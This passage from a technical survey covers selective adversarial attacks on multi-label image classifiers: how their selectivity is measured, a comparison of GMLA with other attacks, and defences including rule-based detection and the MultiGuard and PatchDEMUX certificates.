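Medical imaging is an obvious setting for a selective attack, since hiding one disease from a report that still lists the others might arouse little suspicion. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, attack classifiers that predict 15 diseases, but do not aim to change only chosen labels. They redraw the X-ray with an image generator and adjust the generator's text input until the classifier fails.

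The attack succeeds if the classifier misses every disease that is present. Its other predictions may change freely, so in Song and colleagues' terms, every absent disease belongs to set C and no label is protected. The loss, as described, also rewards false findings because it pushes all predictions away from the true labels.

The attack lowered the classifiers' AUROC to between 0.44 and 0.49. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is strong evidence that the classifiers are fragile, but it is not evidence that an attacker could hide one disease while preserving the other labels. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for only 73.8% of the altered multi-disease images. In the other images, the attack may have changed what the X-ray appears to show, which would violate the requirement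 that an adversarial example keep its true labels.

### Research models and deployed systems

All the selective attacks in this section were tested on research models. Belavadi and colleagues trained their own face classifiers, Guo and colleagues used benchmark photographs, and Tian and colleagues simulated their grids. The attackers also had extensive access to the models. A website doesn't publish the gradients of its age and gender models, so someone protecting a profile photograph would need substitute models or queries. The attack on hidden tasks needs less access, but still requires the exact backbone.

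*SwitchPatch* comes closest to physical use. The patch stays fixed, and the attacker switches its effect with a visual trigger, such as coloured light or a nearby traffic cone. The feasibility proof treats the victim as a multi-label classifier, but the main evaluation covers traffic-sign classification, object detection, depth estimation and segmentation. The experiments, which include an unmanned ground vehicle and real changes in lighting, show that a patch can work in the physical world, but not that it can flip one label of a deployed tagger and preserve the others. Cao and colleagues report transfer to commercial Gemini and GPT models, which are in actual use, but their detailed preservation figures come from open models.

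## Measuring selectivity against standard attacks

A selective attack is worth its added complexity only if it preserves labels that a simpler attack would change. Mahmood and Elhamifar tested this most directly in 2024 by running the target-only attack, the penalised attack, MLA-LP and GMLA against the same classifiers with the same budget. GMLA performed best, but how much of its lead is due to selectivity depends on how one counts the changed labels.

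### The formulas

Let I be the set of attacked images, and let A contain those on which every target label flips. Let A_G contain the images in A whose new labels also obey the label graph, which rules out a "vehicle" with no specific kind of vehicle, for example. Then

success rate = |A| / |I|,

consistency-based success rate = |A_G| / |I|,

NTR = (1/|A|) · Σ (labels in Ψ̄ that flip) / |Ψ̄|,

where the sum runs over the images in A, and Ψ̄ contains every label outside the consistent target set. Mahmood and Elhamifar call the first two measures the naive and semantic-based fooling rates. In their 2025 work on universal perturbations, Mahmood and Elhamifar calculate NTR over every label outside Ω instead, so a parent label that changes along with its child counts as a side effect.

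Tondi and colleagues start from a complete list of desired values, one for each of the |C| labels, and use two other rates:

whole-vector success = (images on which every label has its desired value) / |I|,

per-label success = (labels that end with their desired value) / (|I| · |C|).

Suppose a classifier has the labels "vehicle", "car", "motorcycle", "person", "road" and "dog", and "vehicle" is the parent of "car" and "motorcycle". An attacker wants to remove "car" from four photographs, each initially labeled "vehicle", "car", "person" and "road". The car is the only vehicle in each photograph, so the consistent target set is "car" and "vehicle", and the attack should preserve the classifier's other four labels. The results below are invented.

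| Photograph | Labels the attack removes | "Car" gone | Output consistent | Unintended flips (of 4) | Labels as desired (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car, vehicle | yes | yes | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | car | yes | no | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | car, vehicle, road | yes | yes | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | person, road | no | yes | 2 | 2 |

The success rate is 3/4, or 75%, and the consistency-based rate is 2/4, or 50%. NTR is the mean of 0%, 0% and 25%, which is 8.3%. Only the first photograph has exactly the desired labels, so whole-vector success is 25%, while per-label success is 18/24, or 75%. An attack that did nothing would score 67% on per-label success, because four of the six labels already have the desired value.

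Under the 2025 definition, five labels count as non-target, including "vehicle". The rates for the three successful photographs become 20%, 0% and 40%, so NTR rises from 8.3% to 20% even though the outputs are the same. Results from the 2024 and 2025 papers are therefore not directly comparable.

For each task, Zhe and colleagues subtract the accuracy under attack from the accuracy on clean inputs. A large difference on the attacked task indicates a strong attack, and a small difference on the other tasks indicates stealth. However, this measure can hide changed answers, as accuracy did in the face-classifier tests, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

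### The size and visibility of the perturbation

Besides the maximum norm, papers often report the root mean square change, ‖r‖₂/√N for an input with N values. Its square is the mean squared error.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the original and perturbed images and averages the results. For one patch,

SSIM = (2μμ* + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((μ² + μ*² + c₁)(v + v* + c₂)),

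where μ and μ* are the average brightness before and after the attack, v and v* are the variances, and s is the covariance between the two versions. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the small constants are usually c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009. Identical patches score 1.

SSIM depends heavily on the picture. For example, a perturbation might add or subtract 0.01 at each pixel in an irregular pattern. On a flat patch, such as clear sky, the average stays the same and the variance rises from 0 to 0.0001, which gives an SSIM of 0.90. On a textured patch with a variance of 0.04, the same pattern gives 0.999. In the 2024 comparison on VOC and NUS-WIDE, all the average SSIM scores lie between 0.96 and 0.99, so they barely distinguish the attacks.

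### Results with 35 and 116 labels

Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked three classifiers, ML-GCN, ASL and ML-Decoder, with a budget of ε = 0.01. They chose this budget because the results of every attack had levelled off by that value. The table shows the results for one target label on two of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. MLA-U is the target-only attack, MLA-C is the penalised one and GMLA is the projected one.

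| Classifier and dataset | Attack | Success | Consistency-based success | NTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC | MLA-U | 100.0% | 75.5% | 4.9% |
| ML-GCN, VOC | MLA-C | 99.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% |
| ML-GCN, VOC | MLA-LP | 56.1% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| ML-GCN, VOC | GMLA | 100.0% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | MLA-U | 98.8% | 56.4% | 4.1% |
| ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | MLA-C | 73.6% | 30.4% | 1.0% |
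| ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | MLA-LP | 13.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | GMLA | 95.1% | 84.9% | 1.1% |

MLA-C and GMLA, which are designed to protect the other labels, both flip far fewer of them than the target-only attack does. GMLA preserves about as many of these labels as MLA-C. In the full results' twelve comparisons between the two, with one or two targets on each classifier and dataset, GMLA has the lower NTR in four, MLA-C has the lower NTR in five, and they tie in three. The gap never exceeds 0.3 percentage points.

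GMLA's main advantage on these datasets is that its successful attacks more often leave consistent labels. On ML-GCN, 99.4% of them did, compared with 69% for MLA-C and about 12% for MLA-LP. On ML-Decoder, the shares were about 89% for GMLA and 41% for MLA-C, calculated by dividing the consistency-based rate by the success rate.

The penalty can also reduce the success rate substantially even with 116 labels. On NUS-WIDE, adding it lowers the rate by 25 points on ML-Decoder, but by only 3 on ML-GCN and not at all on ASL, so the reduction evidently depends on the classifier as well as on the number of labels. With GMLA, the success rate on ML-Decoder drops by less than 4 points.

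Success also depends on which labels are targeted. The reported figures are averages over target sets, and the supplement by Mahmood and Elhamifar adds standard deviations for sets of three labels. For ML-Decoder on NUS-WIDE, MLA-C succeeds 63.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 30.6 points, and GMLA succeeds 92.1% of the time, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. Some sets of labels must be much harder to remove than others, but the averages don't show which ones.

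### Results with 9,600 labels

The OpenImages test uses the ASL classifier and a budget of ε = 0.05, five times larger. The numbers in brackets are NTR converted into labels per image.

| Target labels | Success: GMLA | Consistency-based success: GMLA | NTR: MLA-U | NTR: MLA-C | NTR: GMLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.47% (45) | 0.32% (31) | 0.32% (31) |
| 2 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 0.57% (55) | 0.31% (30) | 0.16% (15) |
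| 3 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 0.66% (63) | 0.09% (9) | 0.21% (20) |
| 4 | 98.2% | 80.1% | 0.75% (72) | 0.06% (6) | 0.11% (11) |
| 5 | 96.5% | 82.0% | 0.87% (84) | 0.00% (0) | 0.06% (6) |

With one target, MLA-C and GMLA have the same NTR. With three or more, MLA-C's is lower, but it rarely succeeds, like the penalised version in the earlier ablation. GMLA's advantage here is that it still removes the targets while flipping far fewer other labels than MLA-U.

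The projection adds little to consistency except with two targets. With three, four and five targets, the version that uses the graph but does nothing to protect other labels has consistency-based success rates of 87.6%, 80.1% and 82.1%, almost identical to GMLA's. With two targets, GMLA is clearly ahead, at 93.8% against 77.9%.

Consistency is also easier to achieve on OpenImages than you'd expect from the number of labels, because the official hierarchy covers only 600 classes and the graph has no rule for the other 9,000 or so. Mahmood and Elhamifar drew only half of each target set from the hierarchy. If they rounded down for odd sizes, a single target always came from outside the hierarchy, so removing it couldn't leave a parent without a child. That would explain why even the unprotected version scores 99.7% with one target.

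### From percentages to labels

An NTR of 0.32% on OpenImages means more unintended flips per image than 2.7% on VOC, because the denominator is almost 300 times larger. With one target on VOC, 34 labels remain, and 2.7% of 34 is about 0.9 flips per image. On OpenImages, 0.32% of 9,600 is about 31.

The exact denominator also varies from image to image, because NTR leaves out the parents that have to change with the target. For example, removing "sheep" from a picture with no other living thing also means removing "bovid", "ungulate", "placental", "vertebrate" and "organism". That leaves 29 labels, and 2.7% of 29 is 0.8 labels. The difference is small here, but a paper should give the denominator so readers can check.

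The differences between attacks on VOC look modest when expressed as flips per image. For ML-GCN, the NTRs correspond to about 1.7 flips for MLA-U, 1.0 for MLA-C and 0.9 for GMLA, so GMLA makes about one fewer of these flips than MLA-C in every ten images.

An average NTR doesn't show how many attacks had no side effects. With an average of 0.9 unintended flips over 34 labels, 8% of attacks would have none if no image had more than one flip, and 97% would have none if the flips were confined to images where every label changed. If each label flipped independently with a probability of 2.7%, 39% would have none. Under the same assumption, practically no attack on OpenImages would be free of side effects, since 31 flips are expected. Even at GMLA's lowest rate, 0.06%, only about one in 300 would be. The true shares are probably higher because correlated labels tend to flip together.

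Whole-vector success measures selectivity directly because it requires every label to match the desired one. On a VOC2012 classifier, Tondi and colleagues found that GMLA produced exactly the desired labels on 12% of images when about two labels had to change. Its per-label success was 87.4%, slightly below the 89% that the untouched images would have scored. GMLA's success rate was 100% in the 2024 comparison, but that rate counts only the target labels. Tondi and colleagues' test was also harder for GMLA, since the desired labels came from other photographs and would often have required adding labels as well as removing them. GMLA's perturbations were typically about 0.009 in size, close to the 0.01 budget, but the budget was not the main obstacle, since JMA reached the desired labels on every image with perturbations about a sixth as large.

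### Faults in the measures

NTR covers only successful attacks, so each method is scored only on the images where it succeeded. On VOC this hardly affects the comparison of MLA-U, MLA-C and GMLA, which succeed on almost every image. It matters a great deal for MLA-LP, whose NTR of 0.1% excludes the 44% of images on which it failed.

The selection could even reverse the order of MLA-C and GMLA on ML-Decoder and NUS-WIDE. Suppose GMLA succeeds on every image where MLA-C does. It then also succeeds on another 21.5% of all images. If those images are difficult and GMLA flips 2% of their non-target labels, its NTR on the shared images must be about 0.84% to give the reported average of 1.1%. GMLA would then be more selective on the shared images than MLA-C, whose NTR is 1.0%, although GMLA's published average is slightly worse.

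Mahmood and Elhamifar acknowledge the problem for one variant in their ablation, attributing its low NTR to its few successes. Their transfer test selects images in a similar way. They scaled the perturbations for VOC up to ε = 0.1 and tried each one on a second classifier only if it had fooled the first. GMLA transferred best, but each attack was again tested on its own set of images.

Related labels cause a different problem. NTR doesn't count changes to labels in the consistent target set, whether or not the attacker intended them. If MLA-C removes "car" and accidentally removes "vehicle" too, NTR leaves out the second change, although MLA-C is designed to prevent it. An attacker who needs to keep "vehicle", perhaps because a search engine sorts photographs by that label, would consider the attack a failure.

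The consistency-based rate has the opposite bias, because it is computed with the same graph that GMLA uses to choose its targets. An attack that removes "car" from a photograph with no other vehicle and leaves every other label unchanged is perfectly selective in the strict sense, yet it scores zero on consistency. MLA-C is designed to produce this output, so its low score partly reflects a different goal. A fairer test would give every attack the same expanded target set, as the OpenImages ablation does, and measure consistency with a graph that none of the attacks used. Mahmood and Elhamifar name ConceptNet, another database of relations between concepts, as a possible source for GMLA's graph, and it could supply the independent graph instead. The tester should also measure how many of the model's clean outputs are consistent, since a contradiction in the attacked output can predate the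 attack.

Sun and colleagues built TkMIA to keep accuracy scores stable, so those scores call for the same caution.

Counting flips also misses changes in confidence that don't cross the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, lowering a label's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 flips nothing, while lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label. Yet the first change would have a far larger effect on a service that ranks pictures by probability. Van Thiel's average change in confidence measures these changes. The smallest distance between any preserved label's logit and its threshold is also useful, because it shows how close the attack came to flipping another label.

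NTR also combines two kinds of error, removed labels and added labels. Most labels are absent from any given photograph, and many of those have scores far from their thresholds, so they keep the rate low. If a photograph has four non-target labels present and the attack removes one, NTR on VOC is about 3%, even though a quarter of those labels are lost. Separate rates for removed and added labels would show this loss.

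### A fair comparison

A tester should choose the images and target labels before running any attack and count every image, including those where the attack fails. Liu and colleagues list five tasks introduced by Song and colleagues, including hiding one label, adding a chosen label, and changing one present and one absent label together. Reporting results for each task separately would show whether an attack preserves other labels as well when adding a label as when removing one.

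The attacks also need the same perturbation budget. This is simple for MLA-U, MLA-C and GMLA, which work within a fixed ε. MLA-LP, ML-CW and JMA look for a small perturbation, so the tester can count them as successful only if the result fits within ε. To match attacks on classifiers that choose one class, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calculates either the distortion needed for a fixed success rate or the success rate at a fixed distortion for each pair of original and target classes. Some target classes required much larger perturbations than others, and targeted attacks became easier as the number of input values grew. A comparison of selective attacks should therefore also hold the target labels and image resolution constant.

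The tester should count flips on the saved image, since rounding can undo an attack or change which labels flip. With 256 intensity levels, ε = 0.01 allows a change of 2.55 levels, so each pixel value in the saved image can differ from the original by at most two levels.

The penalty's weight is probably the largest source of unfairness in the 2024 comparison. MLA-C's penalty had no weight to tune, whereas Mahmood and Elhamifar tuned GMLA's threshold τ on OpenImages. In the two-label example from earlier sections, a penalty with a weight of 0.12 flips the target in one straight step of length 0.506 and leaves the kept label's logit at 0.02. The unweighted penalty needs a budget of about 0.68, and the projection needs 0.625. The tuned penalty beats the projection because it can use up the kept label's spare margin. A real network is not linear, and a weight that suits one image may not suit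 another, but the example shows that a penalty that loses to GMLA at a weight of 1 might beat it at another weight.

ML-CW already searches for a suitable weight on each image, and Guo and colleagues adjust the weight during the attack. For MLA-C, the tester could try weights from 0, which gives the target-only attack, to above 1. On OpenImages, dividing the penalty by the number of non-target labels would be a sensible starting point. Every attack should get the same number of gradient calculations for tuning, using images that aren't in the final test.

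Each setting then gives one point on a curve of success against unintended flips, with both averaged over all images. At a tolerance of one flip per image, for example, the attack with the higher success rate is better. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how many flips the attacker can accept. GMLA's supplement has part of such a curve for τ, with five targets on OpenImages. NTR stays between 0.05% and 0.085%, or about five to eight labels, as the consistency-based success rate changes. There is no matching curve for MLA-C.

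Finally, the tester should report the share of all attacked images on which every target flips and no protected label does:

strict success = (images in A with no flip among the protected labels) / |I|.

In the example with four photographs, strict success is 50% if the attacker protects the four labels outside the consistent target set, because the first and second photographs qualify. If the attacker must also preserve "vehicle", only the second qualifies, and strict success is 25%. By publishing both values, the tester would not have to decide for every attacker whether related labels should change. Because all the attacks use the same images, the tester can also count the images on which one attack achieves strict success and another doesn't, which is more informative than comparing two averages.

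### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use parts of this design. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025) varied the penalty weight and reported both success and NTR at each setting. However, they reported no such test for the competing methods, and NTR excludes failed attempts.

Tondi and colleagues (final version 2025) come closest to reporting strict success because they report a whole-vector rate. They test several settings of JMA and ML-CW, so readers can compare success with distortion, but they average distortion over successful attacks only. Their tables also don't separate attacks that missed a target from attacks that flipped an extra label.

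In their 2025 work on vision-language models, Cao and colleagues measure false and preserved answers on the same images. This avoids part of the selection problem, but they check only one unrelated answer per image.

Other recent multi-label attacks, such as those in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* and the chest X-ray work by Pal and colleagues, aren't designed to preserve non-target labels, so their success rates aren't evidence of selectivity. Pal and colleagues also attack classifiers for a single disease, such as pneumonia, which have no other labels to preserve. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* matches attacks carefully, but for classifiers that assign only one class. None of these works combines tuned penalties, a shared set of images that includes those where attacks failed, and a curve of success against unintended label flips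 for competing selective attacks.

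## Defences and detection

A defender can treat contradictions between labels as signs of an attack. Other defences make labels harder to flip, and a few provably keep some labels unchanged under any perturbation below a given size. Most of these defences are designed against attackers who want as many wrong labels as possible, and they often protect a single chosen label less well.

### Checking labels against rules

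Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, turn logical rules about labels into a score. The rule "every car is a vehicle" becomes the penalty

f_car · (1 − f_vehicle),

where f is the model's sigmoid output for a label. The penalty is large only if the model is confident about "car" and not about "vehicle". A rule with two conditions works the same way, so "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird" gives f_flies · f_eggs · (1 − f_bird). The system adds up the weighted penalties for all its rules and rejects an input if the total exceeds a threshold τ. The check is cheap because it uses outputs the model has already computed.

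The values below are invented.

| Output | car | vehicle | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| "Vehicle" removed, "car" kept | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Both removed with confidence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both removed, just below the threshold | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The labels in the last row are consistent, but the penalty is still noticeable because the score uses probabilities instead of final labels. An attack that stops as soon as its targets cross their thresholds, as JMA does, may therefore be detectable. The attacker can avoid this by pushing the probabilities further past the thresholds, which takes a larger perturbation.

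If–then rules hold automatically when their condition is false, so an output with no labels breaks none of them. Melacci and colleagues therefore add rules that require at least one label from a group.

The experiments used three image collections: an animal dataset with 33 labels for animals and their features, CIFAR-100 with 100 classes and 20 parent categories, and PASCAL-Part with 64 objects and parts. The attack lowers the weakest present label and raises the strongest absent one, but doesn't protect the other labels. In the black-box test, the attacker didn't know the rules and trained a substitute model with the same architecture on different data. Rejecting inputs with high scores made the classifiers clearly more robust, and larger sets of rules helped more in the animal tests.

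The defence was less effective on CIFAR-100, where the rules only link classes to their parents. Images that fooled the model often activated both the wrong class and that class's parent, although the attacker hadn't tried to keep them consistent. Mahmood and Elhamifar's label graph encodes the same kind of hierarchy.

The scoring counts a rejected adversarial image as correctly classified, even if the attack on it had failed, so a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score under attack. The results therefore only make sense alongside the false-alarm rate. Melacci and colleagues set τ to reject about 10% of clean validation images. If a service received a million images and 100 of them were attacks, a 10% rate would reject about 100,000 harmless images.

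Melacci and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the model, the rules and the rejection method. This attacker adds the rule score to the attack's objective to find a perturbation that changes the labels without breaking the rules. They acknowledge that this attack always evades detection if the perturbation is large enough. Rejection still helped a little, and on the animal images, classifiers trained to obey the rules took larger perturbations to fool. However, larger sets of rules no longer gave a clear advantage.

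Most of the protection therefore depends on keeping the rules secret. Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers often won't know them, which may be true of specialised rules, such as those about industrial equipment. Their argument is less convincing for everyday labels, since Mahmood and Elhamifar built their graph from WordNet, which anyone can download. GMLA attacks the consistent target set, so it also changes related labels that would otherwise break a rule. Few of its successful attacks against ML-GCN on VOC broke the graph's rules, but that test used only the final labels, so a score based on probabilities might catch some of the attacks.

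The rules also help in training as a penalty on examples with missing labels. On CIFAR-100, with labels for only 30% of the training images, this raised the fine-tuned network's F1 score on clean images from 59.3% to 64.0%. The rules can therefore improve accuracy even if a determined attacker evades the detector.

Song and colleagues found a simpler defence by accident, when saving adversarial images as JPEG files undid their multi-label attacks "to some extent". ML-CW's narrow margins may explain this. They compressed the images after the attacks had finished, so the attacker had no chance to allow for compression by leaving a wider margin.

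### Counting the labels an attacker can flip

A defender who wants to make a classifier more robust first needs to know how vulnerable it is. Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, define attackability as the largest number of labels an attacker can flip on an input within an L2 budget. With 20 labels there are over a million sets to try, so their method, GASE, builds the set greedily:

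1. For every label not yet in the set, divide the distance of its score from the threshold by the length of its gradient.
2. Add one of the labels with the smallest ratios.
3. Attack all the labels in the set, then repeat from the altered image until the budget runs out.

The ratio estimates how long a perturbation must be to flip the label on its own. In the two-label example from earlier sections, it is 1/2 = 0.5 for the target and 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the kept label, so GASE would flip the kept label first. A selective attacker could use the same ratio to find the labels that most need protection.

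A simpler greedy search runs a separate attack for every candidate label in each round. It needs 94 attacks to flip five of 20 labels, while GASE needs four. In the tests, GASE flipped about as many labels as the slower search, and sometimes more. Each count comes from an actual attack, so it is a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker could flip. A defence that only makes the search harder would therefore seem stronger than it is.

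Yang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the classifier's expected loss under the worst attack. The bound rises with the loss on clean data, the size of the perturbation, and the spectral norm and rank of the weight matrices. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The rank of the final layer's matrix is the number of independent directions in which the labels' scores can move.

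This result suggests training with a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The penalty pushes small singular values towards zero, which lowers the rank. In deep networks, Yang and colleagues apply it only to the final layer.

They compared this penalty with adversarial training on four datasets with 16 to 27 labels, including VOC2012 and satellite images of the Amazon. A stronger penalty left fewer labels open to attack on every dataset but lowered accuracy on clean data. Adversarial training alone made little difference to robustness or clean accuracy, perhaps because the training was mild. The two methods together worked better than either alone.

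In GASE, the attacker had access to the gradients of the hardened classifiers and so could adapt to the training. But the goal was to flip as many labels as possible rather than chosen ones. A defence could halve the average number of flips without making a particular label, such as "car", any harder to remove.

The low-rank penalty might still hinder selective attacks specifically. If the final layer's weight matrix had rank 5 and the model had 20 labels, an attacker usually couldn't lower one logit and hold the other 19 fixed. JMA relies on a full-rank Jacobian, which this model wouldn't have. But the penalty may only shrink some of the matrix's singular values without making them zero, and the attacker only needs to preserve the signs of the other logits. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the penalty hinders selective attacks.

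The tests described earlier on multi-task networks and face classifiers are the closest to testing adversarial training against selective attacks, but both have doubtful baselines. In 2026, Heijmans and colleagues reported that adversarial training consistently made their money-laundering detectors more robust to a white-box attacker, but the attacker wasn't trying to preserve chosen labels.

### Guaranteeing a number of correct labels

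A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation within a stated limit. The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, and it doesn't depend on which attacks the designers tested.

Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, presented what they describe as the first such defence for multi-label classifiers. It uses randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers on many noisy copies of the input. MultiGuard works in three steps:

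1. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy of the image.
2. The original classifier returns its top k′ labels for each copy.
3. MultiGuard returns the k labels that appear most often.

A small perturbation can't change these frequencies much, because the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily. If a label appears with probability p, then after any perturbation of L2 norm up to R its probability is at least

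Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The certificate uses these limits to find a number e such that at least e of the image's true labels must be among the k returned.

The certificate does not specify which e labels will survive. Suppose a picture shows a car and a person, and the classifier returns one label per noisy copy. MultiGuard returns the two most frequent labels. Suppose also that R equals σ and the probabilities are known exactly.

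| Label | Probability on the clean image | Limit after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| car (true) | 0.45 | at least 0.13 |
| person (true) | 0.45 | at least 0.13 |
| dog (false) | 0.05 | at most 0.26 |
| bicycle (false) | 0.05 | at most 0.26 |

Neither "car" nor "person" is individually guaranteed to stay in the top two. For example, the probability of "car" could fall to 0.13 while that of "dog" rises to 0.26, and "car" would then drop out if "person" also stayed ahead of it.

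Considering the labels together gives a stronger result. The combined probability of "car" and "person" starts at 0.90 and can't fall below 0.61, so the more probable one keeps at least 0.305. The combined probability of "dog" and "bicycle" can't rise above 0.39, so the less probable one has at most 0.195. "Dog" and "bicycle" therefore can't both outrank the more probable true label, so at least one true label remains in the prediction and the certificate is e = 1.

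An attacker who removed "car" and kept "person" would leave one true label, which is all the certificate guarantees. Similarly, if a picture has four true labels and the certificate guarantees three, the guarantee would still hold if an attacker removed any one of them. The certificate protects a particular label only if the guaranteed count covers all the true labels, as it does when the picture has one true label and e is 1.

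The count also reveals little about added labels. MultiGuard always returns k labels, and k is ten in the default setting for MS-COCO. The average MS-COCO image has only 2.9 true labels, so at least seven labels on a typical list are false, and the certificate doesn't restrict which false labels the attacker puts there.

On VOC 2007, with k = 3 and R = 0.5, MultiGuard's certified precision was 31.3% and its certified recall was 66.4%. Since it returns three labels per image, this precision guarantees an average of about 0.94 true labels per image. Jia and colleagues compare this with an older certificate that they extended to multi-label models. It calculates a safe radius for each label separately, and its certified precision was 24.3%, or about 0.73 true labels per image. The older certificate guarantees fewer labels, but it is more useful against a selective attack because it shows which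 labels are guaranteed.

The radius is also small. Mahmood and Elhamifar used an L∞ budget of 0.01 on VOC. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by that amount gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 3.9, nearly eight times the radius of 0.5, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Using more noise extends the protection to larger perturbations but makes the classifier less accurate on clean images.

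### Certifying each label separately

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) provides a guarantee for individual labels, but against a different kind of attack. It assumes that the attacker can replace one region of the image with anything but must leave the rest unchanged. A printed sticker is a typical example. The main tests assume a patch that covers about 2% of the image.

The method treats each label as a separate yes-or-no prediction and applies an existing single-class defence to each one. The tests use PatchCleanser, which masks different parts of the image so that at least one mask covers the whole patch, then compares the model's predictions. A label is certified if its prediction is provably correct for every allowed patch in every position, so a selective attack using such a patch must fail if it targets a certified label. Absent labels can be certified too, which limits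 the labels an attacker can add.

The table gives precision on MS-COCO at three levels of recall, along with average precision (AP), which summarises the whole range. In the certified rows, every label without a guarantee counts as wrong.

| Setting | Precision at 25% recall | At 50% | At 75% | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, clean images | 99.9% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 91.1% |
| PatchDEMUX, clean images | 99.9% | 99.2% | 87.8% | 85.3% |
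| Certified label by label | 95.4% | 51.0% | 22.7% | 41.8% |
| Certified, using patch location | 95.7% | 56.0% | 26.4% | 44.9% |

The defence lowers AP on clean images by about six points. The certified figures are much lower, with 51% precision at 50% recall, but about 98% of absent labels still have a guarantee at this setting. MS-COCO has 80 labels, of which about 2.9 are present in each image, so roughly 1.5 present labels per image have a guarantee and about 1.4 absent labels lack one. The certificate is therefore much better here at stopping an attacker from adding a chosen label than from removing one. Lowering the decision threshold until 75% of present labels have a guarantee leaves about seven absent labels per image unprotected.

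The method in the last row uses the fact that one patch can't be in two places. Suppose "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner and "people" only to one near the top. None of the three labels has its own certificate, but no single patch can remove them all, so at least one must survive. This raises AP by about three points, but the added guarantee again covers only how many labels survive, not which ones. The attacker can still choose between removing "people" with a patch near the top and removing "dog" and "bicycle" with one in the bottom left corner.

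A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. PatchCleanser's masks can hide small objects, which are common in MS-COCO, and the proof then fails even if no patch would fool the classifier. Jacob and colleagues ran no attacks because they reasoned that the guarantee covers all of them, including those by an attacker who knows the defence. The results therefore don't show how many of the uncertified labels an attacker could flip.

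The guarantee also weakens quickly as the patch grows, and certified AP falls close to zero for patches that cover 32% of the image. The guarantee doesn't cover the faint, image-wide perturbations that most selective attacks use. The certification procedure requires the true labels, so it serves only for evaluation, and an operator can't use it to find out which labels are safe on a new image.
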